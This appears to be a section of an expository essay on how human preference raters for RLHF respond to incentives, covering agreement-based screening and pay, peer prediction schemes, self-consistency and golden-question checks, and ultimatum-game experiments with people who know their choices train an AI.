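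Colluding raters cannot raise each other's accuracy weights by vouching for each other, because each weight depends only on the rater's own record. They can still exaggerate in the same round, and if they are also customers, they can help decide which answers count as right.

New accounts are another weakness of Hao and Duan's rule, because weights only fall. After 500 rounds with an average error of 0.21, an honest rater's weight would be about 0.0035, so a new account that started at 1 would count nearly 300 times as much. Starting newcomers below existing raters prevents this, but it slows the system's response to more accurate newcomers. By the bound in the 2026 paper, a newcomer whose average error is 0.1 lower could need about 430 rounds to overtake a rater with ten times the weight.

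## Raters paid or screened for agreement

Weighting raters by accuracy requires an outcome to check them against. Most developers who collect preferences have none, but they still have to catch careless work. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, summarising September 2026 reporting by 404 Media, some OpenAI projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. One contractor, who had trained models for several firms, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. To find such people, developers often compare a rater's answers with another person's. But a rater whose pay or job depends on matching that person does best by predicting their answer, so the check can make raters' answers depend on one another.

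### Whom raters have to match

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, lists agreement with other raters and with experts as two standard criteria for screening raters. *Users as Annotators* (2025) adds questions with known answers, and contracts that compare raters' reports.

To hire raters for their 2022 InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues had candidates rank model responses and flag sensitive text, then compared the results with their own labels. They looked for about 75% agreement on each task but treated the cutoff as soft. A candidate who could guess the researchers' preferences therefore had a better chance of being hired than one who answered from personal taste, while matching other candidates did not help. Because the test came before the work, it gave raters little reason to keep guessing afterwards, but it may still have selected people whose tastes resembled the researchers'.

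The screening did not produce an unusually uniform group, since a second set of raters, who had taken no screening test, agreed with one another more often than the screened raters did. Ouyang and colleagues also split their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The drop may be this small because the raters shared tastes, or because they were all predicting what the same researchers would prefer.

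*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper, found that agreement was a weak guide to quality. Raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Leaving out the raters with the lowest agreement rates "did not help".

For *HPSv3* (2025), a model of people's preferences among images, 20 professional artists labelled 600 pairs, and would-be raters had to match the artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 pairs drawn from that set. Someone who answers honestly and has an 80% chance of agreeing with the artists on each pair passes 63% of the time. If the chance of agreeing is 70%, they pass 24% of the time. Someone who instead gives the answers they expect the artists gave, and is right 95% of the time, is almost certain to pass, whatever their own taste. The test excludes nearly everyone who answers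 at random, since they pass only 0.6% of the time, but it also excludes many careful people whose tastes differ from the artists'.

Developers also filter raters' answers by agreement. The HPSv3 team trained only on pairs with an "inter-annotator confidence level" above 95%, and *Omni-Reward* (2025) discarded 15% of its benchmark samples because raters reached no consensus. Such filters inflate reward gaps even if every rater is honest. Suppose three independent raters judge each of many pairs, each rater chooses A over B with probability 60%, and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts. All three choose A 21.6% of the time and B 6.4% of the time, so A wins 77% of the pairs that remain. The fitted reward gap is then 1.22, exactly three times the true gap of 0.41.

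Checking raters' reasoning avoids some of these problems. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a dataset meant to capture differences in taste, asked raters to explain some of their choices in writing and had auditors grade the explanations. It removed more than 350 people who failed these and other checks. A rater with an unusual preference can pass such an audit by giving a good reason for it.

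Whether predicting someone else's answer counts as misreporting depends on what the developer wants from raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles: raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about some fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. In the first role, a rater who predicts the designers' answer is doing the job correctly. Agreement among raters is a sensible check when the question has a factual answer. Coyne argues that it is not suitable when raters represent a population, because people with different views should be expected to disagree. The bias described next arises when a developer pays for agreement and then treats the answers as the raters' own preferences.

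### How the majority pulls on a preference

Suppose raters earn a bonus whenever their choice matches that of a randomly drawn colleague, and the bonus is worth J to them in the same units as reward. If a share p of colleagues will choose A, choosing A earns Jp on average and choosing B earns J(1 − p). The bonus therefore adds J(2p − 1) to the advantage of A. If g is the true reward gap, the probability of choosing A is

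P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + J(2p − 1))))

*Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001) studies logistic models of this kind, in which people want to conform to what others do. In equilibrium, raters forecast correctly, so P(A) equals p.

If the true gap is 0.2, 55% of raters would choose A without the bonus. With J = 1, the bonus raises the share to 57% if raters expect 55%. If they then expect 57%, it rises to 59%, and it eventually settles at about 60%. The fitted gap is then about 0.40, twice the true gap. With λ = 0.1, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of A by 52 instead of 7.

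| Pull of agreement, J | Share choosing A | Fitted gap (true gap 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 0.27 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 10%, 40% or 95% | −2.20, −0.42 or 2.88 |

The last row has three answers because a strong enough pull can sustain a majority for either response. Near an even split, raising the expected share by one percentage point raises the actual share by J/2 points. If J is below 2, each adjustment is smaller than the one before, and raters settle on a single majority. If J is above 2 and raters are indifferent on average, a small lead for either response grows until most raters choose it. A true preference for A makes a majority for B harder to sustain, so a gap of 0.2 raises the threshold for J from 2 to about 2.6.

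With a J of 3, 90% of raters might choose B because each expects the others to, even though they all lean towards A. The 40% solution is unstable because the share choosing A would climb to 95% if it were slightly above 40%, and fall to 10% if it were slightly below.

No published estimate of J for RLHF raters seems to exist. J could be large, because a contractor who will never use the chatbot may care little about which response wins, so even a modest bonus could outweigh an honest preference.

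A single choice share is not enough to estimate the pull J either. A 60% share is consistent with a true gap of 0.4 and no pull, a gap of 0.2 and a pull of 1, or raters with no preference and a pull of 2.03. More raters would make the estimate of the share more precise but would not rule out any of these combinations.

One remedy is to give some raters no information about colleagues' answers and no reward for matching them. Both conditions are needed because raters who hope for a bonus can guess the majority answer without seeing it. When both hold, J is zero, and the log-odds of these raters' choices give a direct estimate of g.

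The other remedy is to vary raters' expectations at random. Suppose a developer persuades one random group that 30% of colleagues chose A and another that 70% did. If the true gap is 0.2 and J is 1, 45% of the first group and 65% of the second will choose A, or log-odds of −0.2 and 0.6. Dividing the 0.8 difference in log-odds by the 0.8 difference in 2p − 1 gives J = 1, and the midpoint of the two log-odds gives the true gap of 0.2. The developer could avoid deceiving raters by showing each group a different real sample of earlier answers.

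This is the same exclusion restriction that the hunters' analyst needed, and it can fail in the same way. A rater who hears that 70% chose A may conclude that A really is better, so the estimate of J would include both the wish to conform and the change in the rater's own opinion. Economists have long struggled with such problems. Blume, Brock and colleagues write in a review of the field, which includes experimental methods, that a mature "social econometrics" has yet to emerge.

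### Paying for correlation instead of agreement

Peer prediction pays raters according to how their answers relate to one another, but is meant to remove the reward for guessing the majority. The VCG charges instead depend on a rater's influence over the policy.

Suppose Alice and Bob compare a new model's responses with an old model's on many prompts. Each prefers the new response 80% of the time. They both prefer the new response with probability 0.68, both prefer the old one with probability 0.08, and disagree with probability 0.24. Bob answers honestly, and Alice earns 1 each time her choice matches his. She averages 0.76 per prompt if she answers honestly and 0.80 if she always chooses the new response, because when she prefers the old response, Bob agrees with her only 40% of the time.

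*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes correlated agreement, a form of peer prediction that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Alice earns 1 if her answer matches Bob's on the same question and loses 1 if her answer matches Bob's answer to a different question.

| Alice's behaviour | Plain agreement | Correlated agreement |
|---|---|---|
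| Honest on every question | 0.76 | 0.76 − 0.68 = 0.08 |
| Always chooses the new model | 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 = 0 |
| Prefers the old response and says so | 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20 |
| Prefers the old response but chooses the new | 0.60 | 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20 |

If all raters always choose the new model, each earns 1 per question under plain agreement, which is more than they would earn by answering honestly. Under correlated agreement they earn nothing, because their answers match as often on different questions as on the same question.

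Correlated agreement treats questions as interchangeable draws from one pool, which is wrong for comparisons among several responses, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A probably beats C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) bases payments on this relation. Suppose Alice says that A beats B, a second rater compares a third response, C, with B, and a third rater compares C with A. Alice earns 2 if the other two raters say that A beats C and C beats B, loses 2 if they say that B beats C and C beats A, and otherwise earns nothing.

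An example shows why raters earn more by answering honestly. Suppose all six rankings of three responses, A, B and C, are equally likely. Raters pick the better of two responses ranked next to each other 75% of the time, and the best over the worst 90% of the time. If Alice prefers A to B, A is probably good and B is probably bad, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Alice earns 0.37 on average if she answers honestly and loses 0.37 on average if she gives the opposite answer.

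Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium for a broad family of choice models, including Bradley-Terry. Raters earn no more in any other equilibrium where they all use the same strategy. If everyone answers at random or always gives the same answer, the expected payment is zero. If everyone reverses every answer, the payment is the same as for honesty, so the developer needs some outside knowledge to tell the two apart. The method may also require up to six times as many comparisons as the developer would otherwise collect.

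The researchers tested the payments on 249 people's existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Over 75% of people would have earned a positive amount for their true rankings, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Nobody received these payments, so the test does not show how people respond to them. To avoid large differences in taste, the researchers chose women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in two areas of Japan.

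Such differences can make honesty unprofitable. In the example, if Alice's ranking is the reverse of her colleagues', she loses 0.37 on average by answering honestly and would earn 0.37 by misreporting. Honesty is profitable only if more than half of the colleagues who determine her payment share her tastes. Chen and colleagues consider this condition reasonable for judgements of language models' quality but not for polarised subjects such as politics. On such subjects, the scheme would pay raters in the minority to report the majority's view.

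A related assumption is that all raters hold the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) call this unrealistic in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Their participants are language models, and each gets a higher reward if its answer helps another model, the expert, predict a third model's answer. They prove that honesty is still approximately optimal when beliefs differ, if there are enough participants and experts, all drawn from the same population. Suppose the gain from lying must stay below 0.1 and the guarantee may fail 5% of the time. For yes-or-no questions, their formula could then require about 1,300 participants and 1,300 experts if the two constants that limit how much beliefs vary add up to 2. That is practical for a large platform but not for a team of 40 contractors.

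### Raters who dislike risk

Most peer prediction schemes make honesty best on average. That is enough only if a rater values every extra point equally, which a rater who needs a certain score to keep the job does not. Suppose Alice answers two questions under correlated agreement, and each serves once as the question to match and once as the comparison. If she answers honestly, her average score is 0.08, but she has a 2.9% chance of getting the lowest possible score, −1. If she always chooses the new model, she gets exactly 0. She may prefer the certain 0 if she would lose her job for scoring −1.

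Zhang and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger guarantee, which they call stochastic dominance. An honest rater must be at least as likely to reach any given score as a rater who uses any other strategy, assuming the other raters are honest. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, whatever their attitude to risk.

A simple way to achieve this is to turn the score into the chance of winning a fixed prize. In the two-question example, a score of −1 becomes a 0% chance, 0 becomes 50% and 1 becomes 100%. Alice then has a 54% chance on average if she answers honestly, and 50% if she always chooses the new model. Because there are only two outcomes, attitude to risk no longer matters. However, the result of a single lottery depends little on how hard someone worked. For plain agreement over 100 questions, using a single lottery makes the score ten times less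 sensitive to effort relative to its random variation. Zhang and colleagues recover part of the lost sensitivity by dividing the questions into groups, holding a lottery for each group and averaging the results.

They also propose enforced agreement, which needs no lottery. The developer fixes in advance how many times each answer should appear, for example 50 times each in 100 questions. If Alice chooses the new model 80 times, the scheme flips 30 of those answers at random before counting her matches with Bob. Honest answers then give her 55 matches on average, compared with 50 if she always chooses the new model. She gains nothing by overusing the popular answer, because the scheme flips the excess. The developer can still train on her original answers.

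Enforced agreement has the stronger guarantee when there are two possible answers and raters' judgements are positively correlated, but it can fail with more answers. Zhang and colleagues simulated 50 workers, using patterns of agreement from a dataset of chemists' judgements about compounds, and paid a bonus to workers scoring above the 75th percentile. Enforced agreement needed the smallest budget to sustain a given level of effort, and its advantage grew as the target level rose. The advantage may be smaller for ordinary preference data. When the order of two responses is random, "first" and "second" are about equally common answers, and the researchers found a rival scheme more sensitive in that case.

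None of these guarantees applies to a cue that every rater can see, because the proofs cover only strategies based on a rater's own judgement of the pair. Suppose raters agree to choose the longer response, or each guesses that the others will. In the three-response example, their answers are then perfectly consistent, and each rater earns 0.67 on average, compared with 0.37 for honesty. The developer would therefore pay more for answers about length than for answers about quality. Following the cue is also an equilibrium, since a rater who judged quality instead would match the others less often.

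Chen and colleagues also do not rule out equilibria in which raters use different strategies and earn more than honest raters do. They think these equilibria are unlikely because they require complicated coordination, but a rule as simple as "choose the longer one" requires hardly any coordination. Their model assumes that raters care only about payment, so it does not cover raters who want to steer the policy.

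### Checking raters against themselves

A developer can check a rater without comparing them with other people by asking them the same question twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, compare this check with expert review, which they call the workhorse of current quality control. In their model, a rater judges carefully with probability η, which the developer wants to estimate, and otherwise flips a coin.

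Comparing raters' answers with an expert's gives little information about η when the choices are close. Suppose that on every pair, careful raters and the expert each choose A with probability 70%. A fully careful rater agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs agrees 56.4% of the time. The developer would need more than 10,000 checked answers to tell these two raters apart with a 5% chance of each kind of error.

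With repeated questions, the probability of giving the same answer twice is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ measures how inconsistent even a careful rater is. If δ is 0.1, a fully careful rater repeats an answer 95% of the time and one who is careful on 80% of pairs does so 86% of the time. About 110 repeated questions are then enough to tell them apart. The check doesn't depend on whether the rater's tastes match anyone else's.

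Liu and colleagues applied the comparison to four preference datasets. They calculated how well the best possible expert test could do, even if it used the true probability of each choice. On three of the four datasets, it needed 100 to 500 answers per rater to reduce errors to a reasonable level. If each rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to recheck much of their work. Self-consistency did better over a wide range of sample sizes, especially where most choices were close.

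This advantage depends on a small δ, and people may not be consistent enough for that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If these people were fully careful, δ would be 0.64, and the developer would need about 1,900 repeated questions instead of 110. The sample is small, and some participants may have been careless, but a developer who assumed a δ of 0.1 would mistake ordinary changes of mind for laziness. The PRISM rater described by Ghafouri and colleagues, who gave one reply three very different scores, would fail the check whether they were careless or had no opinion.

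Scoring raters on self-consistency gives them no reason to predict other people's answers, but it rewards being predictable. A rater who always picks the longer response gives the same answer every time and looks more careful than an honest rater. The model of Liu and colleagues excludes this strategy because careless raters in it can only choose at random.

They then ask how to base pay on the check. A linear contract raises pay steadily with the rate of consistent answers, while a binary contract pays a bonus only above a cutoff. Both fall short of what the company could achieve if it could observe effort directly. With n checked answers, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under a linear contract and 1/√(n log n) under a binary one. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the linear contract's shortfall to a quarter and the binary contract's to a little under half. No other contract can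 make the shortfall shrink at a faster rate than the linear one does.

### Questions with known answers

Some developers hide questions with known answers, called golden questions, among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analyses a contract that pays a base wage plus a bonus if a rater's estimated effort passes a test. If a rater's effort were fixed and clear of the cutoff, the chance of misjudging them would fall exponentially with the number of questions, n. Because raters adjust their effort to the test, randomness in who receives the bonus falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

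Suppose raters must get 90% of the golden questions right to earn a bonus. A rater who is careful on 90% of questions and flips a coin on the rest gets 95% right on average. With 20 golden questions, that rater passes 92% of the time, and being careful on every question would raise this to 100%. With 100 golden questions, the rater already passes 99% of the time, so being careful on the remaining questions earns almost nothing more. Adding golden questions therefore measures effort more accurately, but it also lets raters reduce their effort until their accuracy is close to the cutoff. The company then has to change the cutoff or the bonus to keep effort up.

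Golden questions should have clear answers and look like ordinary questions. To find them, Liu and colleagues propose taking the pairs about which an existing reward model is most confident and having human experts filter them. They tested one reward model on six datasets of human preferences, and on most of them it matched the human answer over 90% of the time for the 10% of pairs it was most confident about. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred golden questions, because raters can defeat a small set more easily.

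An experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, compared golden questions, which are realistic checks, with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". The researchers divided raters into those who got every check right and those who made at least one mistake. The two groups differed more in accuracy on the ordinary questions when the checks were golden questions. This is evidence that golden questions identify careful raters better than attention checks do. It is weaker evidence that a bonus makes people more careful, because the experiment didn't compare raters with and without a bonus.

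Golden questions give raters less reason to guess the majority answer than agreement pay does, because almost everyone gives the same answer to a clear question. But a reward model that favours long responses may also be most confident about pairs where one response is much longer. Unless the experts remove such pairs, raters will earn the bonus by sharing the model's bias. Because golden questions must have clear answers, they also don't check how raters handle close choices. A rater who notices this can work carefully on easy pairs and answer at random on the contested ones, which are the pairs where the developer most needs to know what people prefer.

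## Experiments with people who know their choices will train an AI

Even if nobody pays raters for agreement, those who know that an AI will learn from their choices, and who care how it behaves, may change their answers to teach it. Most research on strategic raters consists of proofs and simulations, in which the researcher decides what the raters want. Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool of Washington University in St. Louis instead observed real people, and found that those who believed they were training an AI turned down money that others accepted.

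### Paying to refuse an offer

The experiments used the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 and costs the proposer $8. People often reject offers below about 30% of the total, even though someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer. A prominent explanation is that unfair offers make responders angry enough to punish the proposer.

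A responder who is training an AI proposer has another reason to reject low offers, because the AI may learn from the rejections to make higher ones. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested whether people act on this. The researchers recruited people through Prolific and randomly assigned 110 to a training group and 103 to a control group. Everyone played 24 rounds as the responder, half with a human partner and half with an AI. Offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and the researchers counted $1 to $3 as unfair.

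The experimenters told the training group that an AI would learn from their answers and that they would face this AI in a follow-up session within a few weeks. In every round, this group saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder that the offer would train AI. The control group knew about the follow-up session but heard nothing about training.

The sums at stake were tiny. The researchers picked one round at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so a $3 offer was worth at most 15 cents. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected every unfair offer gave up 5 cents on average. The follow-up session would pay 15%. If all its rounds were against the trained AI, an increase of about 33 cents in the AI's average offer would make up for the loss. Rejecting unfair offers could therefore be profitable if one person's answers had that much effect on the AI.

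The training group accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group (p = 0.01) and about as many fair ones (p = 0.58). If people in the training group had merely become careless or hostile, they would probably have rejected more fair offers too.

A second experiment tested whether people would do the same for someone else's benefit. The researchers told 127 people that they would later face the AI they trained, and another 107 that only other participants would face it. A control group of 101 again heard nothing about training. Both training groups accepted fewer unfair offers than the controls (p < 0.001 for each).

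The published test statistics imply the following falls in acceptance relative to the control group, in standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how much individual participants differ from one another.

| Training group | Fall for unfair offers | Fall for fair offers |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, would face the AI | 0.36 | None detected |
| Second experiment, would face the AI | 0.62 | 0.47 |
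| Second experiment, only others would face it | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Chance could explain why people who expected to face the AI changed more in the second experiment than in the first. The difference for fair offers probably came from offers of $4, which the second control group accepted more often than either training group did. The researchers count $4 as fair, but a person who considers only an equal split fair would want to teach an AI not to offer it.

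Treiman and colleagues found no significant difference between people who trained the AI for themselves and people who trained it for others (p = 0.69). With groups this size, the true difference could be as large as 0.3 standard deviations, which is nearly the size of the effect in the first experiment. The result shows that people will train an AI at their own expense without expecting to meet it, but expecting to meet it may still make a difference.

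The webcam picture is a weakness of the design. Only the training groups saw it, and a reminder of a camera may make people feel watched and behave in ways they can defend. A control group that saw the same picture, with a caption saying that nobody would use the answers for training, would have separated the effect of feeling watched from the effect of knowing that the answers would train an AI.

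### Behaviour that outlasted the training

The researchers then ran a larger series of experiments, reported in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*). The series comprised five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* from Washington University in St. Louis. People again changed their choices to teach the AI to make fair proposals, whether or not they could benefit directly.

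Treiman and colleagues invited people back for a second session and told them that this time no AI would learn from their responses. Those who had trained an AI in the first session still played differently from those who had not. The researchers conclude that the new way of playing had become a habit.

Habit is only one possible explanation. After turning down $3 several times, a person might decide that $3 is unacceptable, or might want to be consistent. The difference matters to a developer because if it is a habit, the person's choices no longer match their preference, whereas if the person has changed their mind, the choices match a preference that the training task helped to create. In either case, the task changed the person supplying the data, so the assumption that the system being trained does not affect raters' answers also fails.

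The persistence also makes the data harder to correct. A developer might want to estimate the effect of teaching by comparing raters who know about the training with raters who do not. People who have trained an AI before, including most experienced contractors, would be poorly suited to the second group because some of the earlier effect could remain.

### Later gain, fairness or intuition

People might reject more offers to earn more later, because they want AI to treat people fairly, or because the mention of training strengthens a gut reaction against unfairness. The first experiment of 2023 fits all three explanations. Kool favoured the first explanation for that experiment, telling TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, that it was "not super surprising" for people to give up a little money now to gain later.

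Later gain does not explain why people also rejected more offers when only others would face the AI. They might still have hoped for a favour in return, with each participant training a fair AI for the next. Treiman and colleagues raised this possibility and suggested testing it by removing the follow-up session. TRIADS describes a variant close to this test, in which the researchers told people that nobody in the study would meet the AI after its training. The results were very similar, even though no participant could repay the favour or benefit from it.

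The strongest evidence against later gain as the motive for rejecting unfair offers comes from experiments that reversed the AI's role. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three experiments in which people trained an AI responder instead of an AI proposer. In a follow-up session, that AI would respond to proposals from them or from other participants. Participants who would later make proposals to the AI could earn the most if it accepted any offer. If the sum is $10, a participant can keep $9 if the AI has learned to accept $1, but only $5 if it has learned to insist on an equal split. Accepting unfair offers during training would therefore have earned these participants more money both immediately and later, but they still rejected them.

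Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people relied on intuition when they trained the AI. Other research on the game makes this plausible. *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers* found that people are more likely to accept unfair offers if they score well on tests of cognitive reflection, which measure whether someone stops to check a tempting first answer. Kool suggested in the Washington University in St. Louis account that participants might not be thinking about future consequences at all. The researchers had not asked them about their motives.

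But the 2025 experiments contrast intuition guided by social norms with deliberate pursuit of personal gain. Someone could also think carefully, see that a fair AI will cost them money, and train one anyway. That person would reject the same offers as someone acting on intuition, so the experiments rule out selfish calculation much more convincingly than a considered wish for fairness.

A wish to teach the AI does not easily explain why the behaviour persisted after training, at least as the direct cause. No AI was learning in the second session, so rejecting an offer could not make one fairer. The wish may have started the behaviour, but something else must have kept it going. Intuition alone does not explain the difference between the groups, because the control group presumably had the same gut reactions to a $2 offer. An explanation based on intuition must add that the thought of training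 an AI strengthens those reactions or makes people more willing to follow them.

More recent experiments suggest that a passing mention of training is not enough to change people's behaviour. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, copied the consent notices that websites show users. In the first of two experiments, they varied whether participants could opt into AI training and whether they could read about how their data would train AI for future participants. Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read the information rejected more unfair offers. In the second, participants spent about as long reading a detailed notice as a brief one, and both notices changed behaviour in the same way.

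Treiman and colleagues conclude that information about training changes people's choices only if they engage with it. This suggests that people change their choices deliberately rather than by reflex, but the participants decided for themselves whether to read the information. People who read a consent notice may also care more about fairness, and they might have rejected more offers without reading anything. The researchers could separate these explanations by comparing everyone who had the chance to read with everyone who had no chance to. If a fifth of people read and doing so raised their rejection rate by 20 percentage points, the whole group's rate would rise by 4 points, which only a large experiment could detect.

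All these follow-ups come from the same laboratory. An independent experiment gives less reason to think that people train AI for the good of strangers. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, paired students in Frankfurt and made one member of each pair the dictator, who chose 30 times between two ways of dividing points with the other. A real learning algorithm then used these choices to predict what the dictator would choose in a 31st case, and the prediction determined part of both students' pay. The experiment had 161 dictators in five groups.

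In one group, the researchers told dictators that their choices would also help train the algorithm for a future pair of participants. These dictators were no less selfish than dictators whose choices affected only their own pair. Dictators in another group, who would later receive half of what the future dictator got from the algorithm's choice, were no fairer either. When the researchers added a 50% chance that this later payment would depend on the future receiver's share instead, dictators chose the more equal option over the selfish one more often. Only a tenth of their expected earnings depended on a receiver's share, and Klockmann and colleagues found the change too large for a simple calculation of expected pay to explain. They suggest that people viewed the choice with more detachment because they were uncertain about their own position.

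The two sets of results do not contradict each other outright. Every dictator in Frankfurt, including those in the baseline group, knew that an algorithm was learning from them, so the comparison shows the effect of adding future strangers, not of training itself. Each group had only 30 to 34 dictators, and the researchers had planned for an effect of about 7 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The games also differ, because a fair dictator gives money to someone, while a responder who rejects an unfair offer takes money away from someone stingy. Still, if people's choices came from a general wish to make AI treat strangers well, that wish should have appeared in Frankfurt too.

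A selfish plan for later gain is therefore the least likely explanation of the American results, though it may have contributed to the results of the first experiment. It is still unclear whether participants really wanted AI to be fair or had a stronger gut reaction. A developer would have good reason to respect a wish for fair AI, but less reason to copy a gut reaction.

### Two things a reward model could be meant to learn

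Suppose that 70% of ordinary responders would accept $3 out of $10, but only 45% of responders who know they are training an AI would. These figures are invented, and the real difference may be smaller. A reward model fitted to the ordinary responders' choices would estimate the reward for accepting $3 minus the reward for rejecting it as ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. If the model were fitted to the trainers' choices instead, the difference would be ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.20. The sign changes even though the trainers might have accepted the $3 as often as the ordinary responders if they had not known they were training an AI.

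The second reward model is wrong for a developer who wants an assistant to handle offers as its users ordinarily would. If the starting model accepts and rejects equally often and the divergence penalty has a λ of 0.1, the ideal policy would accept $3 almost every time with the first reward model but only 12% of the time with the second. Under the second, users who would normally be content with $3 would usually get nothing.

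The same data could benefit people if the AI makes the offers. Suppose an AI proposer can offer $3 or $5, keeps the rest of the $10, and maximises its expected earnings. Suppose also that 95% of both groups accept $5.

| Data the AI learns from | Expected earnings from offering $3 | Expected earnings from offering $5 | Offer it makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary responders | 7 × 0.70 = 4.90 | 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 | $3 |
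| Responders who know they are training it | 7 × 0.45 = 3.15 | 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 | $5 |

The trainers' data underestimate how often ordinary people accept $3 by 25 percentage points. Yet the data lead the AI to make the offer that the trainers presumably wanted. Ordinary responders who later meet this AI get $4.75 on average instead of $2.10. Correcting the "bias" in the data would stop the AI from learning to make that offer and leave these responders worse off.

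The trainers may not have misreported their preferences. A responder can have one preference about 15 cents and another about how an AI should treat people. Only the first matters in an ordinary round, but both matter when an AI is learning, and rejecting the offer may honestly express the second. Similarly, a chatbot user might enjoy a flattering reply but rate it poorly in the hope that the chatbot will stop flattering people. A developer who discarded that rating as insincere, or adjusted it to recover what the user had enjoyed, would train a more flattering chatbot than the user wants.

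The strongest argument for treating the teaching behaviour as the right target is that developers use reward models to train policies. A choice in the control group affects a single payment, so the person making it has no reason to consider what would happen if an AI behaved the same way thousands of times.

Even so, a developer who wants to know how people would like the AI to behave cannot simply copy the training group. Their choices combine the two preferences. Let g be the log-odds of rejecting an offer in ordinary circumstances, and let T be the extra weight that a person gives to the effect on the AI. Then

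log-odds of rejecting = g + T

In the example, the ordinary preference g is −0.85 and the training group's log-odds are 0.20, so T, the strength of the wish to teach, is 1.05. The training group's data alone give only the sum of g and T. Someone who badly needed the money might reject nothing and still want the AI to be fair.

T also depends on how much influence people think they have on the AI. If T is proportional to that influence, someone who expects to contribute a tenth as much will have a T of about 0.1 and will reject $3 32% of the time, close to the ordinary 30%. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025, *European Economic Review*) found that people chose more selfishly when their own decisions had less effect on what an algorithm learned, and that the resulting algorithms favoured selfish choices. They attribute this to a weaker sense of responsibility rather than a change in incentives.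 Whatever the cause, choices collected by a platform with millions of contributors might contain much less teaching than those in a small study, even if the contributors want the same kind of AI.

People must also guess what the AI will do with their choices. Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants how it would learn. It might have been trying to earn as much as possible, to make fair offers or to leave the participant with as little as possible. A person who wants fair offers should reject low ones if the AI earns money only when people accept. But if the AI copies the responder, the same rejections teach it to turn down money. Developers can interpret a person's choices correctly only if they know what that person believed about the AI. Formal models of teaching try to infer those beliefs.

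Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by asking people about the AI directly. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) asked people which actions in economic games were socially appropriate, both for human decision-makers and for language models acting on someone's behalf. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* asked 2,508 people, in five studies, to choose whether an AI assistant in a group task should follow the principle of giving priority to the worst-off member or that of maximising the group's total. Direct questions separate people's views about the AI from their desire for 15 cents. However, people can state a principle at no cost, whereas the responders who rejected $3 gave up money for theirs.

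Not everyone who teaches an AI wants it to be fair. In 2016 Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist and antisemitic messages, and the company shut it down within 16 hours. If developers train an AI to match the choices people make when they know they are teaching it, they give more say to the people who care most about changing it, for good or bad reasons. Ordinary behaviour is less open to such campaigns, because people who are not thinking about the AI have no reason to steer it.

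### From offers of money to comparisons of text

In all the experiments, people online made one simple kind of choice, with an obvious fairness norm, for a few cents. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake, so participants might have given up less to train the AI if the offers had been worth $100. They also caution that the result may not extend to other bargaining games.

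Comparing two chatbot responses differs from the ultimatum game in ways that could make teaching either more or less important. A contractor usually earns the same amount whichever response they pick, so teaching doesn't reduce their pay, and even a slight wish to influence the model could decide a close comparison. But a contractor who is asked which response is better is already judging how an AI should behave, so their ordinary preference and their teaching preference may be nearly the same, leaving g + T close to g. The gap is probably larger for a chatbot's users, who rate replies to questions they wanted answered.

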